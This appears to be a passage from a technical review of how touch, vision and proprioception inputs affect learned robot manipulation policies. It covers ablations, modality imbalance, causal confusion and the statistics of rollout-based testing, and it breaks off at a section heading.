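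VTAM's ablations also suggest that success depends on how the model uses touch data. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions, all with a working touch sensor. When they fed touch features straight to the action expert, the robot failed every attempt at moving chips, wiping and placing a disk on a peg. When they restored touch prediction but left out the force stand-in, success was 10% on chips, 10% on wiping and 55% on the disk task, compared with 90%, 95% and 75% for the full model.

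### Why adding a sensor may not help

The simplest way to add touch to an existing VLA is to give it the gel camera's picture as an extra image. Yuan and colleagues tried this with π0.5 in their VTAM tests, and its average success rate fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. The difference is only one potato-chip trial, so it doesn't show that touch did harm, but adding the image didn't improve the results.

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the question more broadly in *Tac2Pix*. They trained four kinds of policy, including a small VLA, on three simulated tasks for a robot hand: moving a cube, pushing a cube into a slot and turning a cross-shaped valve. They trained each policy once with cameras alone and once with each of four standard ways of adding touch. The tests used 121, 60 and 50 starting positions respectively, far more than most real-robot studies use.

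With the cameras unobstructed, adding touch raised the success rate in 19 of 48 comparisons with the camera-only version of the same policy, lowered it in 28 and left it unchanged in one. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but others are not. One method of adding touch reduced a policy's success rate at moving the cube from 71.9% to 42.1%.

Luo and colleagues attribute such failures to a mismatch between the two kinds of data. An image shows where things are, but a touch reading is just a number from somewhere on the hand, so the policy has to learn how the two correspond from a few dozen demonstrations. Their method, Tac2Pix, instead uses the robot's joint angles and the camera's position to calculate where each touch sensor appears in the image, then draws a spot there that gets larger and brighter with force. The spots form a fourth image channel beside red,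 green and blue.

This version beat the camera-only policy in 10 of the 12 combinations of policy and task. The position of the spots seems to matter. Shifting them by 100 pixels lowered success at moving the cube from 77.7% to 67.8%, below the camera-only policy's 71.9%. On a real robot the benefit was smaller. This version succeeded in 40 of 60 rollouts, compared with 34 for the camera-only policy, and the difference could well be chance. The gains were much larger when the cameras were partly blocked.

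The modest gains may also be due to how the demonstrations were recorded. The operators controlled the hand through a headset and glove and could not feel what it touched. The robot's sensors recorded every contact, but the operators could react only to what they saw, so a policy that imitates them has few examples of correcting a grasp by feel. Teams that plan to add touch sensors should ask whether their demonstrators will have touch feedback too.

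Average gains can also hide large differences between tasks. In *Equivariant Visual-Tactile Diffusion Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Wong, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained their policy with and without touch on the eight simulated tasks of the UniVTAC benchmark. Touch raised average success from 68.1% to 80.9%, with 40 rollouts per task. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from one task, lifting a bottle, where success rose from 15% to 80%. On the four tasks that involve inserting an object or pulling one out, the gains were between zero and 7.5 points. The researchers say one reason is that their policy doesn't use touch to correct a poor approach. The fusion method also mattered, since three simpler ones raised the average by only 1.3 to 6 points.

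### A general model that reads touch as pictures

In *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (October 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a model with no specialised touch components. They gave it gel-camera pictures through the same input as any other image. Instead of training it further, they put excerpts from one to three successful demonstrations into the prompt, each with the images before and after a short series of actions. Astra then controlled the robot in the usual cycle, a few small movements at a time.

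The researchers ran every scene twice, with and without touch. The camera-only runs used the same demonstrations and the same excerpts from them, but with the touch images removed. This isolates the effect of touch better than most comparisons do.

On UniVTAC, adding touch raised average success from 76.3% to 93.8%. On OpenViTac, a newer benchmark with 11 simulated tasks, the average rose only from 80.6% to 81.8%. Across the two benchmarks, six tasks improved, nine were unchanged and four got worse. The table lists the tasks that changed, with successes out of ten scenes unless noted.

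| Task | Benchmark | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out a key | UniVTAC | 3 | 9 |
| Insert into a hole | UniVTAC | 6 | 10 |
| Insert an HDMI plug | UniVTAC | 5 | 8 |
| Lift a can | UniVTAC | 8 | 10 |
| Insert a block, version 1 | OpenViTac | 4 | 7 |
| Sort by hardness | OpenViTac | 7 | 9 |
| Insert a tube | UniVTAC | 10 | 9 |
| Sort by weight | OpenViTac | 5 | 4 |
| Pick the empty can | OpenViTac | 7 | 5 |
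| Insert a block, version 2 | OpenViTac | 23 of 30 | 21 of 30 |

Even the small gain on OpenViTac depends on how the average is calculated. Astra succeeded in 104 of 130 scenes both with and without touch. The average rises by 1.2 points with touch only because it gives the block task, which has 30 scenes, the same weight as a task with ten.

Seven of the nine unchanged tasks were already at 100% with cameras alone, so touch could not improve them. The four declines were one or two scenes each and could be due to chance. A perfect score on ten scenes is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 72%.

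The recordings suggest how touch helped and hurt. In one successful attempt to pull out a key, Astra noted a twist in the gel image and released the strain before pulling again. When sorting by weight, it sometimes judged a heavy block to be light because the gel's sideways stretch was faint. In three of these scenes, Astra got the answer right with cameras alone by loosening its grip slightly and watching whether the block slipped. In one attempt to pick the empty can, it compared the cans for so long that it chose the right one only at action 370 of 400 and had too few actions left to move it.

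Another study from the same month supports the insertion result with a much larger sample. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on the same hole task in 100 scenes, and touch raised its success rate from 31% to 99%. Without touch, the robot kept pressing, backing off and trying again at nearly the same angle. The researchers gave Astra measurements of how deeply the gel was pressed and written guidance distilled from demonstrations. Their average with touch happens to be 93.8% as well, but it covers only five UniVTAC tasks.

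With cameras alone, the same model succeeded at the hole task 60% of the time in one study and 31% in the other. How much touch helps therefore depends partly on the prompt and the rest of the set-up.

All of these Astra results come from simulation, where sensors don't drift or wear. *OpenViTac* (2026) reports that its simulated touch readings still differ from real ones. Astra's slow responses are another obstacle, with a median of 14 seconds in the runs with touch.

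### Comparing with published results

Yang and colleagues also compare Astra with specialised touch policies. The best published averages were SimpleTouch's 70.9% on UniVTAC and OpenVTLA's 68.7% on OpenViTac. Astra beat both, even when it used only cameras. On these benchmarks, a more capable model made up for the lack of a touch sensor.

Astra's margins over the other policies are less reliable than the comparison between Astra with and without touch. Yang and colleagues took the other policies' scores from earlier papers, which generally used 100 scenes per task, but tested Astra on only 10 to limit the cost. They also changed the success rule for moving a potato chip. The original rule requires the robot to release the chip and withdraw its hand in a particular sequence, while theirs accepts any intact chip resting stably in the target area. Astra scored 100% on this task both with and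 without touch, so the change doesn't affect the measured value of touch. But it favours Astra over OpenVTLA, which scored 69% under the original rule. Leaving the task out reduces Astra's lead from 13.1 points to 11.3.

Published baselines for the same model can also vary widely between papers. In the figures that Yang and colleagues cite, π0.5 lifts the can 59% of the time and inserts the tube 34% of the time. The VTAM paper reports 6% and 74% for the same tasks. The averages over all eight tasks are almost identical, at 41.1% and 41.4%, so comparing only the averages would not reveal these differences. A new touch policy could show a much larger gain on can lifting when compared with the VTAM paper's baseline than with the one Yang and colleagues cite.

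### When a "touch" task can be solved by looking

In one UniVTAC task, the robot grasps a cylinder and is meant to sort it by type using touch. Astra sorted the cylinders correctly in every scene without touch, because their different surface textures are visible in the camera image. It also sorted objects by roughness from visible ridges. Yang and colleagues remark that people can easily overlook such details, and this applies to benchmark designers too.

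Whether a task requires touch therefore depends on the policy. On the cylinder task, π0.5 scores 48% without touch, about the same as guessing between two types. The camera-only policy of Wong and colleagues scores 87.5%, which they too attribute to visible texture. Testers who tried only π0.5 would conclude that the task needs touch.

The cameras may also affect how much touch helps. Six of UniVTAC's eight tasks provide only a fixed camera, while every OpenViTac task adds a wrist camera. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why touch helped less on OpenViTac. The bottle-lifting results don't fit a simple rule, though. The camera-only policy of Wong and colleagues, which has only a wrist camera, succeeded 15% of the time, while π0.5 succeeds more than 90% of the time without touch.

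Sorting by weight looks like a better test. Nine policies without touch scored between 28% and 53%, while OpenVTLA scored 89% with touch. Astra also had touch but scored only 40%, which suggests that it failed to extract the information available in its touch data. A task like this can help show whether a policy uses the touch data it receives.

To build more such tasks, Yang and colleagues recommend using objects that look identical but differ in mass, friction or stiffness. Designers can also vary appearance independently of the hidden property, for example by making half of the heavy blocks and half of the light blocks red and the rest blue, so that colour doesn't reveal mass. A camera may still reveal the property once the robot moves, as it did when Astra used camera images to check for slipping. Designers can test for this by running the best available camera-only policy on the task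 and seeing whether it succeeds.

### Removing touch versus retraining without it

Testers can measure the contribution of touch in two ways. One is to take a policy that learned with touch and remove the touch input during the test, keeping the scenes and demonstrations the same. The other is to train a new policy without touch on the same demonstrations and test it on the same scenes. Writing S(training inputs → test inputs) for the success rate, with V for vision and T for touch:

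reliance = S(V+T → V+T) − S(V+T → V)

benefit = S(V+T → V+T) − S(V → V)

Reliance is how much a policy's success rate drops when its touch sensor is removed. Benefit is how much higher its success rate is than that of a policy trained without touch. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time with touch and 20% when a tester removes the sensor, while a policy trained without touch succeeds 85% of the time. Reliance is then 70 percentage points and benefit is only 5. Losing the sensor would make this robot fail most of the time, even though a robot designed without one would do nearly as well as this robot does with touch.

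*Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* warns that policies may learn visual shortcuts and ignore touch. Removing touch input from such a policy does not change its performance, even if better training would have made the sensor useful.

When testers remove a sensor's reading from a trained policy's input, they have to put something in its place. A row of zeros may be unlike anything in the training data, so some of the drop in success may come from the unusual input rather than the lost information. A recorded "no contact" reading is closer to the training data, but it is false whenever the robot is holding something. Testers should report which replacement they used.

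The Astra study falls between the two methods. Yang and colleagues removed touch from the demonstrations as well as from the live input, so Astra never saw an example that relied on a sensor it lacked. Because Astra learns the task from its prompt, this resembles retraining but takes much less work. It is a quick way to check whether a proposed benchmark task can be solved from camera images.

To decide whether to buy a sensor, the right comparison is with a model retrained without it, with everything else kept the same. Other differences can easily slip in, as *SimpleTouch* (2026) shows. Its camera-only ablation switches off the touch components and keeps the same training data and π0.5 backbone. But on insertion tasks, the ablation executes 25 actions between observations, while the π0.5 baseline in the paper's main results executes 50. Observing twice as often gives a robot more chances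 to correct itself, with or without touch.

Success rates also vary by chance between training runs. Luo and colleagues trained each of their real-world cube-moving policies three times. With a clear view, the camera-only version averaged 41.7% success (standard deviation 4.7 points between runs) and Tac2Pix averaged 46.7% (standard deviation 2.4 points). If they had trained each version only once, they could have found no gain or one twice as large.

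Smaller improvements take more rollouts to detect. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 60% to 90% requires about 30 rollouts per version, while a rise from 70% to 80% requires about 290. Most real-robot tests in this field could therefore detect an improvement as large as the first, but would probably miss the second, which amounts to preventing a third of the failures.

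## Why do trained models ignore some of their sensors?

A policy can receive a sensor's readings in every control cycle and still barely use them. When a trained model relies too much on one kind of signal and underuses another, researchers call it modality imbalance. It can happen even when the sensors and code work correctly, because it comes from training policies to imitate recorded demonstrations, as engineers do for most of these models.

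In imitation learning, a person performs the task many times, usually by remote control, while the robot records its sensor readings and the actions the person commands. The basic form, behaviour cloning, then adjusts the network π until its outputs match those actions:

minimise the average of ‖π(o_t) − a_t‖² over all recorded timesteps t

Here o_t stands for all the inputs at time t and a_t for the demonstrated action. The formula doesn't measure whether the task succeeds or which input the policy used to predict the action. It also counts every timestep equally. If a reach toward a cup takes 60 timesteps, a policy that just continues the current motion predicts nearly all of the actions correctly. The few timesteps in which the hand slows, turns or closes decide whether the robot gets the cup, but they contribute little to the average.

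Nobody chooses how much a policy relies on each input. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) notes that training determines this only implicitly. A policy can also rely unevenly on different parts of a single input. *Scale Up Strategically* (Qi, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that six robot models relied mostly on the colour words in an instruction and less on the verb and the size.

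### How an easy signal crowds out a useful one

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, explain the imbalance through the gradient, the quantity that tells the training software how to change each weight. Their policy has two branches. One turns camera images into visual features f_v, and the other turns the hand's pose and gripper opening into proprioceptive features f_s. A final network combines them into a predicted action â:

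â = (ψ_s(f_s) + ψ_v(f_v)) · W + b

ψ_s and ψ_v are the parts of the first layer that handle each set of features, and W and b belong to the layers that both share. With the squared error L = ‖â − a‖², the chain rule gives the gradient for the weights ω_v of the visual branch:

∂L/∂ω_v = 2(â − a) · ∂â/∂f_v · ∂f_v/∂ω_v

The factor (â − a) is the error of the whole policy, and it also appears in the gradient for the proprioceptive branch. If proprioception alone brings the prediction close to the demonstrated action, this factor shrinks toward zero and the visual branch almost stops learning.

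Proprioception usually reduces the training error sooner than camera images do. When a gripper closes, its proprioceptive reading falls from 1 to 0, while the camera image changes by a few pixels.

A toy policy with one weight per input shows how training can leave a sensor almost unused. Suppose that in every demonstration the correct action equals the proprioceptive signal s, and that the visual signal v carries the same information at a tenth of the strength, so v = 0.1s. The policy predicts â = w_s·s + w_v·v, with both weights starting at zero. Each training step changes w_s ten times as much as w_v, and w_s also multiplies a signal ten times as large, so proprioception's contribution grows a hundred times as fast as vision's. When the error reaches zero, proprioception supplies 99% of the prediction and vision 1%. The policy fits the demonstrations perfectly, but it barely responds if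 the object is moved so that only v changes.

The gradient argument is incomplete because proprioception cannot locate an object, so the errors that only vision can correct should remain and keep the visual branch learning. Demonstrations leave fewer of these errors than this suggests, because the demonstrator has already seen the object and moves the hand toward it. The hand's recent path therefore indicates where the object is, and the policy of Lu and colleagues receives the last five observations. With only 100 demonstrations, a network can also partly memorise which hand positions lead to which actions. Neither clue is reliable when the policy controls the robot, because the recent path then comes from the policy rather than from a demonstrator who has seen the object.

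### Where in a task the harm occurs

Lu and colleagues trained policies with and without proprioception on eight simulated tasks. The objects started in random positions, while the gripper always started in the same position. Adding proprioception lowered success on all eight tasks. They report an overall deficit of 15.8%, but average success across these tasks fell from 72.6% with vision alone to 62.8% with both inputs, a relative drop of about 13%.

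An intervention on a task called "assembly", in which the robot picks up a part and fits it onto a base, tested when the harm occurs. The vision-only policy controlled the robot except for ten timesteps, when the policy with both inputs took over. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving forward, but noticeably reduced success while the robot was locating the base or fitting the part. These are motion-transition phases, in which the robot's movement changes and it needs to see where the target is.

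This test alone doesn't prove that the policy was neglecting its camera. Fitting a part onto a base leaves less room for error than crossing empty space, so even a slightly worse policy would fail more often there. Two further results do suggest neglect. After the researchers changed the training to favour vision, the same swaps had only a slight effect. They also froze the visual branches of policies trained with the ordinary and changed methods, then trained a new output network on each. The branch from ordinary training reached 61% on assembly, and the one from the changed training reached 74%. With objects outside their training positions, the figures were 45% and 69%.

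### Slowing down the dominant input

The changed training method is called Gradient Adjustment with Phase-guidance, or GAP. It keeps proprioception but slows its learning when vision should matter most:

1. For each demonstration, an algorithm computes how the hand's position, its orientation and the gripper opening change from one timestep to the next.
2. It cuts the recording into stretches in which the motion keeps a consistent direction. The cuts mark the transitions.
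3. A small recurrent network turns these sharp cuts into a probability ρ that each timestep belongs to a transition.
4. During the first half of training, the software shrinks the updates to the proprioceptive weights ω_s, where η is the normal learning rate:

ω_s ← ω_s − λ(1 − ρ) · η · ∂L/∂ω_s

With the chosen λ = 0.3, an update is 30% of its normal size in steady motion (ρ = 0) and 3% in a likely transition (ρ = 0.9). Updates to the visual branch keep their full size throughout.

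| Training method | Average success, 8 simulated tasks | Successes, 6 real tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 72.6% | 76 of 120 |
| Vision and proprioception | 62.8% | 52 of 120 |
| Both, with proprioception randomly masked in training | 73.3% | 70 of 120 |
| Both, with GAP | 80.7% | 99 of 120 |

With GAP, proprioception improved performance instead of reducing it, even though the sensor and the demonstrations were unchanged. The readings therefore contained useful information that ordinary training used poorly. GAP had the same effect on Octo, a generalist robot policy from 2024 whose developers had reported that proprioception seemed to make it worse. When Lu and colleagues trained Octo further on four simulated tasks, it averaged 83% with vision alone, 73% with both inputs, and 90% with both inputs and GAP.

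It is less certain that the timing of the slowdown explains the gain. The published algorithm averages ρ over each training batch. If a batch mixes 128 timesteps from many moments, that average hardly varies, and GAP would act mostly as a lower learning rate for proprioception. GAP is also sensitive to the setting λ. On assembly it reached 94% with λ = 0.3, but 77% with 0.1 and 70% with 0.8, close to the 75% of ordinary training. The researchers describe 0.1 as too little damping, but in their formula a smaller λ means more damping, so anyone reproducing GAP should test both higher and lower values.

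### Removing proprioception

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, used a simpler method and removed the proprioceptive input. They trained π0 to put a pen in a holder, using 300 demonstrations on a table 80 cm high, and then changed the table's height. The results table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Version | 80 cm (as in training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
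|---|---|---|---|
| With proprioception | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| With proprioception, readings corrected for the new table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| With proprioception, trained with up to 5 cm of random error in hand height | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Without proprioception, ordinary wrist camera | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Without proprioception, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

Correcting only the robot's reported state raised success from zero to 100%, while the camera images still showed the same scene. The policy had learned to act at particular hand heights, and those heights were wrong at a new table.

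Across the study's real-world tasks, removing proprioception raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% at new horizontal positions. Most of the horizontal tests moved the target object by 5 or 10 cm.

One condition for these gains is that the policy outputs relative hand movements, such as "two centimetres down from here". When Zhao and colleagues had it output absolute hand poses or joint angles, the version without proprioception failed every attempt at new heights and positions. Relative joint movements also failed, because the same joint rotation moves the hand differently when the arm is in a different posture.

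The cameras must also show everything the task requires. The main set-up used two wrist cameras, one above the hand and one below, each with a field of view of about 120° × 120°. With no wrist camera, success on the pen task was 22% at new heights and 13% at new positions, compared with 98% and 58% for the wide-angle pair. The wide-angle cameras didn't fit on the robots that folded shirts and fetched bottles, but even without them, removing proprioception raised success at new positions from 18% to 83% for shirts and from 12% to 78% for bottles.

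Also removing the overhead camera raised success at new positions from 58% to 100%. A fixed overhead view changes when the object moves, while a wrist camera that has followed the object shows much the same picture as in training.

The training data made proprioception an unusually easy shortcut. The researchers deliberately kept the table height and target position constant, so absolute hand position predicted the right action almost perfectly. More varied data helped only a little in their test. When the demonstrations covered table heights from 75 to 84 cm, the policy with proprioception succeeded in 12% of attempts at 72 and 90 cm, which were still outside the training range. Vision-only policies, however, may need further training when the background changes, and they sometimes moved the idle arm of a two-armed robot unexpectedly.

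### Evidence that proprioception helps

In other experiments, policies performed better with proprioception. *Scaling Proprioceptive-Visual Learning with Heterogeneous Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example. Its model, HPT, learned from many robots' data, using separate vision and proprioception encoders for each robot. On a real-world sweeping task, a policy trained from scratch succeeded 43.3% of the time with proprioception and 26.7% without it. Including proprioception in HPT's pretraining, instead of adding it afterwards, raised success from 63.3% to 70.0%. These results come from one task with at most 45 trials per version, but they are consistent with the readings containing useful information.

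The most controlled comparison, *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, trained π0.5 without state input and with five ways of supplying it. On 45 short simulated tasks, success was 54.6% without state and between 55.7% and 57.7% with it. Only the largest gain was clearly distinguishable from chance. State helped more on 20 longer tasks, where the policy has to keep track of its progress. Success rose from 28.4% without state to 39.0% when the action-generating part of the model received the last eight readings. Eight copies of the current reading gave only 30.8%, so most of the gain came from information about recent movement. Much longer histories reduced success, especially on tasks with knobs and switches.

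*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both effects in one policy, π0. The researchers closed the robot's gripper just before it reached a cup, so proprioception indicated a grasp while the camera showed an empty gripper. π0 carried on to the destination without the cup in 46 of 50 attempts. When they replaced the proprioceptive input with zeros, it did so in only 17 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But zeroing the input also cut success in normal operation from 70% to 40%.

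That loss appears to measure reliance rather than benefit, in the previous section's terms, because Li and colleagues describe zeroing an input, not training a new policy without it. It therefore doesn't show that a policy needs proprioception. On the LIBERO simulation benchmark, for example, zeroing the state reduced π0's success from 94.2% to 90.5%, but the version that Zhao and colleagues trained without state scored 94.5%, compared with 93.8% for the version trained with it.

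| Study | Policy | Test | Without proprioception | With proprioception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | From scratch | One real sweeping task | 26.7% | 43.3% |
| *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* | π0.5 | 45 short simulated tasks | 54.6% | 55.7–57.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues | π0 | LIBERO | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| Lu and colleagues | From scratch | 8 simulated tasks, random object positions | 72.6% | 62.8% |
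| Zhao and colleagues | π0 | Pen task at new table heights | 98% | 0% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each study tested. When conditions match the training data, proprioception usually helps a little or makes no difference, though it can help more when the task requires memory of recent movement. When the object or table moves outside the training range, a policy that has tied its actions to absolute hand positions can fail completely. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* reports both results for the same pen task, in which the policy succeeded every time at the original height with or without proprioception.

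Lu and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern neatly, because their policies did worse with proprioception even when the objects stayed within the training range. They trained most of these policies from scratch on a few hundred demonstrations or fewer, which may have left the visual branch weak. But weak vision can't be the whole explanation, since the pretrained Octo model showed the same drop.

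*Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that policies are more robust when engineers encode the state relative to the start of each attempt instead of in absolute coordinates. This could preserve information about movement while hiding the table's exact height, which may give engineers an alternative to keeping the input unchanged or deleting it.

### Causal confusion

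Sometimes an input predicts the demonstrator's action without having caused it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both imitate the driver's recorded actions well. On the road, the network that sees the light drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light comes on only after braking, so it can't prompt the network to brake for a pedestrian. The other network can't see the light, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

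The paper calls this causal misidentification, now usually called causal confusion. It arises because the previous situation and action influence both the current inputs and the demonstrator's next action, so an input can be correlated with that action without affecting it. In the notation of causal inference, ordinary training estimates p(A | X), the probability of action A when the demonstrator happens to observe X. A reliable policy requires p(A | do(X)), the probability of A when somebody sets X by hand. Switching the dashboard light on by hand would not make a human driver brake, so the light has no causal effect on braking.

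The hand-height readings in the pen task resemble the brake light. The demonstrator aimed for the pen, which brought the hand to a certain height, and closed the gripper at that height because the pen was there.

de Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control problems and three Atari games, adding the previous action to the policy's inputs. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. The policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that could see the number predicted held-out demonstrations more accurately and yet played worse. The researchers also cite another team's simulated driving results, in which adding the car's past positions improved prediction but nearly halved the distance driven and nearly doubled the collisions.

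A policy can therefore have low error on held-out recordings and still suffer from causal confusion. Those recordings come from the same demonstrator, so the misleading correlation holds in them too. The correlation breaks down only when the policy's own actions determine what it observes next, which is one more reason to test with rollouts.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trained one network with random subsets of its inputs switched off, then ran it on the task with different subsets and used the scores to work out which inputs to keep. On two control problems, this identified the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of attempts. But the number of possible subsets grows quickly, with 2ⁿ subsets for n inputs. The method also needs each input to represent a separate aspect of the scene, which raw camera images don't provide.

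Later work found many related problems. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies policies that learn to repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) adds examples of cars that stay stopped because they are already stopped, and of robot models that largely ignore changes to their instructions. It also reports that some researchers reject the causal explanation and instead blame distribution shift caused by the policy's own small errors. The problem remains unsolved under either explanation. So far, each case has needed its own fix, unless an expert labels the situations that the policy gets into, which is expensive.

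### Why touch is easy to ignore

The input a policy neglects depends on how easily the policy can predict the next action from each input, averaged over the demonstrations, and not on how much data each input contains. A policy given both vision and touch tends to rely mostly on vision. But a policy can also neglect images in favor of proprioception, even though an image contains far more numbers than a proprioceptive reading.

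Touch does badly on that measure because its readings stay near zero until contact. In the toy policy above, a touch signal τ with weight w_τ has the gradient

∂L/∂w_τ = 2(â − a) · τ

which is zero whenever τ is zero. If the fingers touch something in a fifth of the timesteps, the other four fifths teach this weight nothing. The visual weights learn from all of them, so by the time touch has something to contribute, vision may already predict most of the action.

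A policy can learn to ignore touch when the operators who recorded its demonstrations couldn't feel what the robot's hand was touching, as with Tac2Pix. The operators acted on what they saw, so wherever the cameras show the same things, the policy can imitate them perfectly without using touch.

The VTAM experiments suggest what this neglect looks like inside a model. Yuan and colleagues measured how much attention one layer of the action expert gave to touch while the robot moved a potato chip. In the full model, touch received 26% of the attention during contact and 22% otherwise. In a version that didn't predict a stand-in for force, the shares were 21% and 20%, so contact hardly changed them. These figures come from one layer in one episode, and attention to a signal doesn't guarantee that it affects the action. But they fit the much lower success rate of the version without force prediction.

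Some of the comparison policies in that study also closed the gripper above the chip and continued toward the plate without it. π0 made the same mistake with the cup, although its cameras showed that the gripper was empty.

GAP weakens the dominant input, while VTAM strengthens the neglected one, touch, by adding a prediction that is hard to make without it. Another approach hides randomly chosen inputs during training, though *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* points out that this ignores which input dominates.

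### How an unused input distorts a test

A policy that ignores an input looks robust to faults in that input because they can't affect it. For example, a policy whose code never reads proprioception would pass every test that uses faulty joint readings.

Lu and colleagues' data show a milder version of this. They tested their assembly policies under new lighting, with new colours, and with objects outside the training positions. Relative robustness, shown in brackets, is a policy's success rate in each of these tests divided by its success rate under normal conditions.

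| Condition | Vision only | Vision and proprioception |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.6% | 74.6% |
| New lighting | 73% (0.88) | 74% (0.99) |
| New object colour | 75% (0.91) | 76% (1.02) |
| New table colour | 80% (0.97) | 72% (0.97) |
| New object positions | 78% (0.94) | 62% (0.83) |

Changes in lighting and object colour barely affect the policy with both inputs, partly because it makes less use of the image. Some of this robustness may be real, since lighting doesn't affect joint readings and they can still guide steady movements. But the policy is no more successful than the vision-only one under new lighting. Moving the objects reveals how little it uses the image, because only the camera can show where they are.

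Correcting the imbalance can lower a policy's relative robustness score while raising its success rate. With GAP, the policy's relative robustness to new object colours falls from 1.02 to 0.88, but its success rate under those colours rises from 76% to 83%.

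## How many test conditions does each extra sensor add?

An extra sensor adds only a few new faults, but each can occur together with any fault the robot could already have. As engineers add sensors, a test plan that checks one fault at a time therefore grows slowly, while one that checks every combination soon becomes impossible to run.

### Counting the combinations

A robot might have six input channels: a scene camera, a wrist camera, a depth camera, proprioception, a wrist force sensor and a touch pad. If each channel can be normal, noisy, delayed or missing, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations, including the one in which every channel is normal.

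Only 18 of these combinations contain exactly one fault (six channels with three faults each). Another 135 contain exactly two, because there are 15 pairs of channels and nine ways for both channels in a pair to be faulty. The remaining 3,942 combinations all have three or more faults. For k channels with m possible faults each, the counts are:

single faults = km
two-fault cases = ½k(k − 1)m²
all combinations = (m + 1)ᵏ

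| Channels | Single faults | Two-fault cases | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 90 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 18 | 135 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 21 | 189 | 16,384 |

A seventh channel, such as a microphone, adds three single faults and 54 two-fault cases, but it multiplies the number of combinations by four.

At 50 rollouts each, the 18 single faults need 900 rollouts, the two-fault cases need 6,750, and all 4,096 combinations need 204,800. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rollout on a real arm took about a minute, including resetting the scene. At that speed, non-stop testing would take 15 hours for the single faults, just under five days for the two-fault cases, and 142 days for all the combinations.

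Real test designs have more faults than this. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulation benchmark with 22 perturbations at three severities each, which makes 66 settings with one perturbation each. At 200 rollouts per setting, testing one model takes 13,200 rollouts. Testing every pair of perturbations would mean 231 pairs with nine combinations of severity each, or 2,079 settings and 415,800 rollouts per model. Chen and colleagues tested one perturbation at a time and left combinations to future work.

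The total of 2,079 ignores the order in which two perturbations are applied, which sometimes matters for images. Blurring a picture and then covering part of it leaves a patch with sharp edges, while covering it first and then blurring smears those edges. Testers can avoid doubling the count by applying perturbations in the order they occur in a real camera: dirt on the lens, then noise in the sensor, then compression in the software.

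### How many rollouts does one condition need?

The number of conditions is only half of the cost, because a success rate measured from a few rollouts is imprecise. If a policy succeeds in a share p of n independent rollouts, the usual approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 rollouts, its measured success rate is 80%, plus or minus 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be 70% or 90%. Halving that uncertainty takes four times as many rollouts. With 15 rollouts, a typical number for a real-robot task, the uncertainty at 80% success would be about 20 points either way.

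If a fault lowers success from 80% to 70%, 50 rollouts per condition would usually miss the drop, just as they would miss a small gain from a new sensor. Using the same starting scenes in both conditions helps a lot. If a policy succeeds in 40 of 50 scenes normally and in 34 of 50 unrelated scenes with a noisy force sensor, a gap that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. If the 50 scenes are the same, and six went from success to failure while none went the other way, the probability falls to about 3%. Chen and colleagues pair their rollouts this way. Reusing scenes is easy in simulation, but on a real table somebody has to put every object back in its original place.

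A perfect score also leaves room for failures. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in n rollouts is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives approximately

q ≈ 3/n

So 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. To show with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 rollouts without a failure in each condition. The formula is too pessimistic for very small samples, but even by an exact calculation, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. This is a problem for benchmarks that spread their rollouts over many tasks. LIBERO-MOR's 200 rollouts per setting consist of five on each of 40 tasks, which is enough to estimate an average but too few to tell much about any one task.

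Testing many conditions also produces false alarms. If none of the 153 single and double faults in the six-channel example had any effect, a significance test with a 5% threshold would still flag about eight of them. To screen these out, testers can repeat the flagged conditions with new rollouts before anyone works on a fix.

These rollout counts are for measuring every condition separately. Estimating the average over all conditions takes far fewer rollouts. A tester who draws combinations at random, in proportion to how often they occur in use, can estimate the overall success rate to within about 11 points from 50 rollouts, whether there are 18 combinations or 4,096. But the sample will probably contain none of the rare combinations, and a robot that always fails under one of them can still have a high average.

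### Covering every pair in 19 tests

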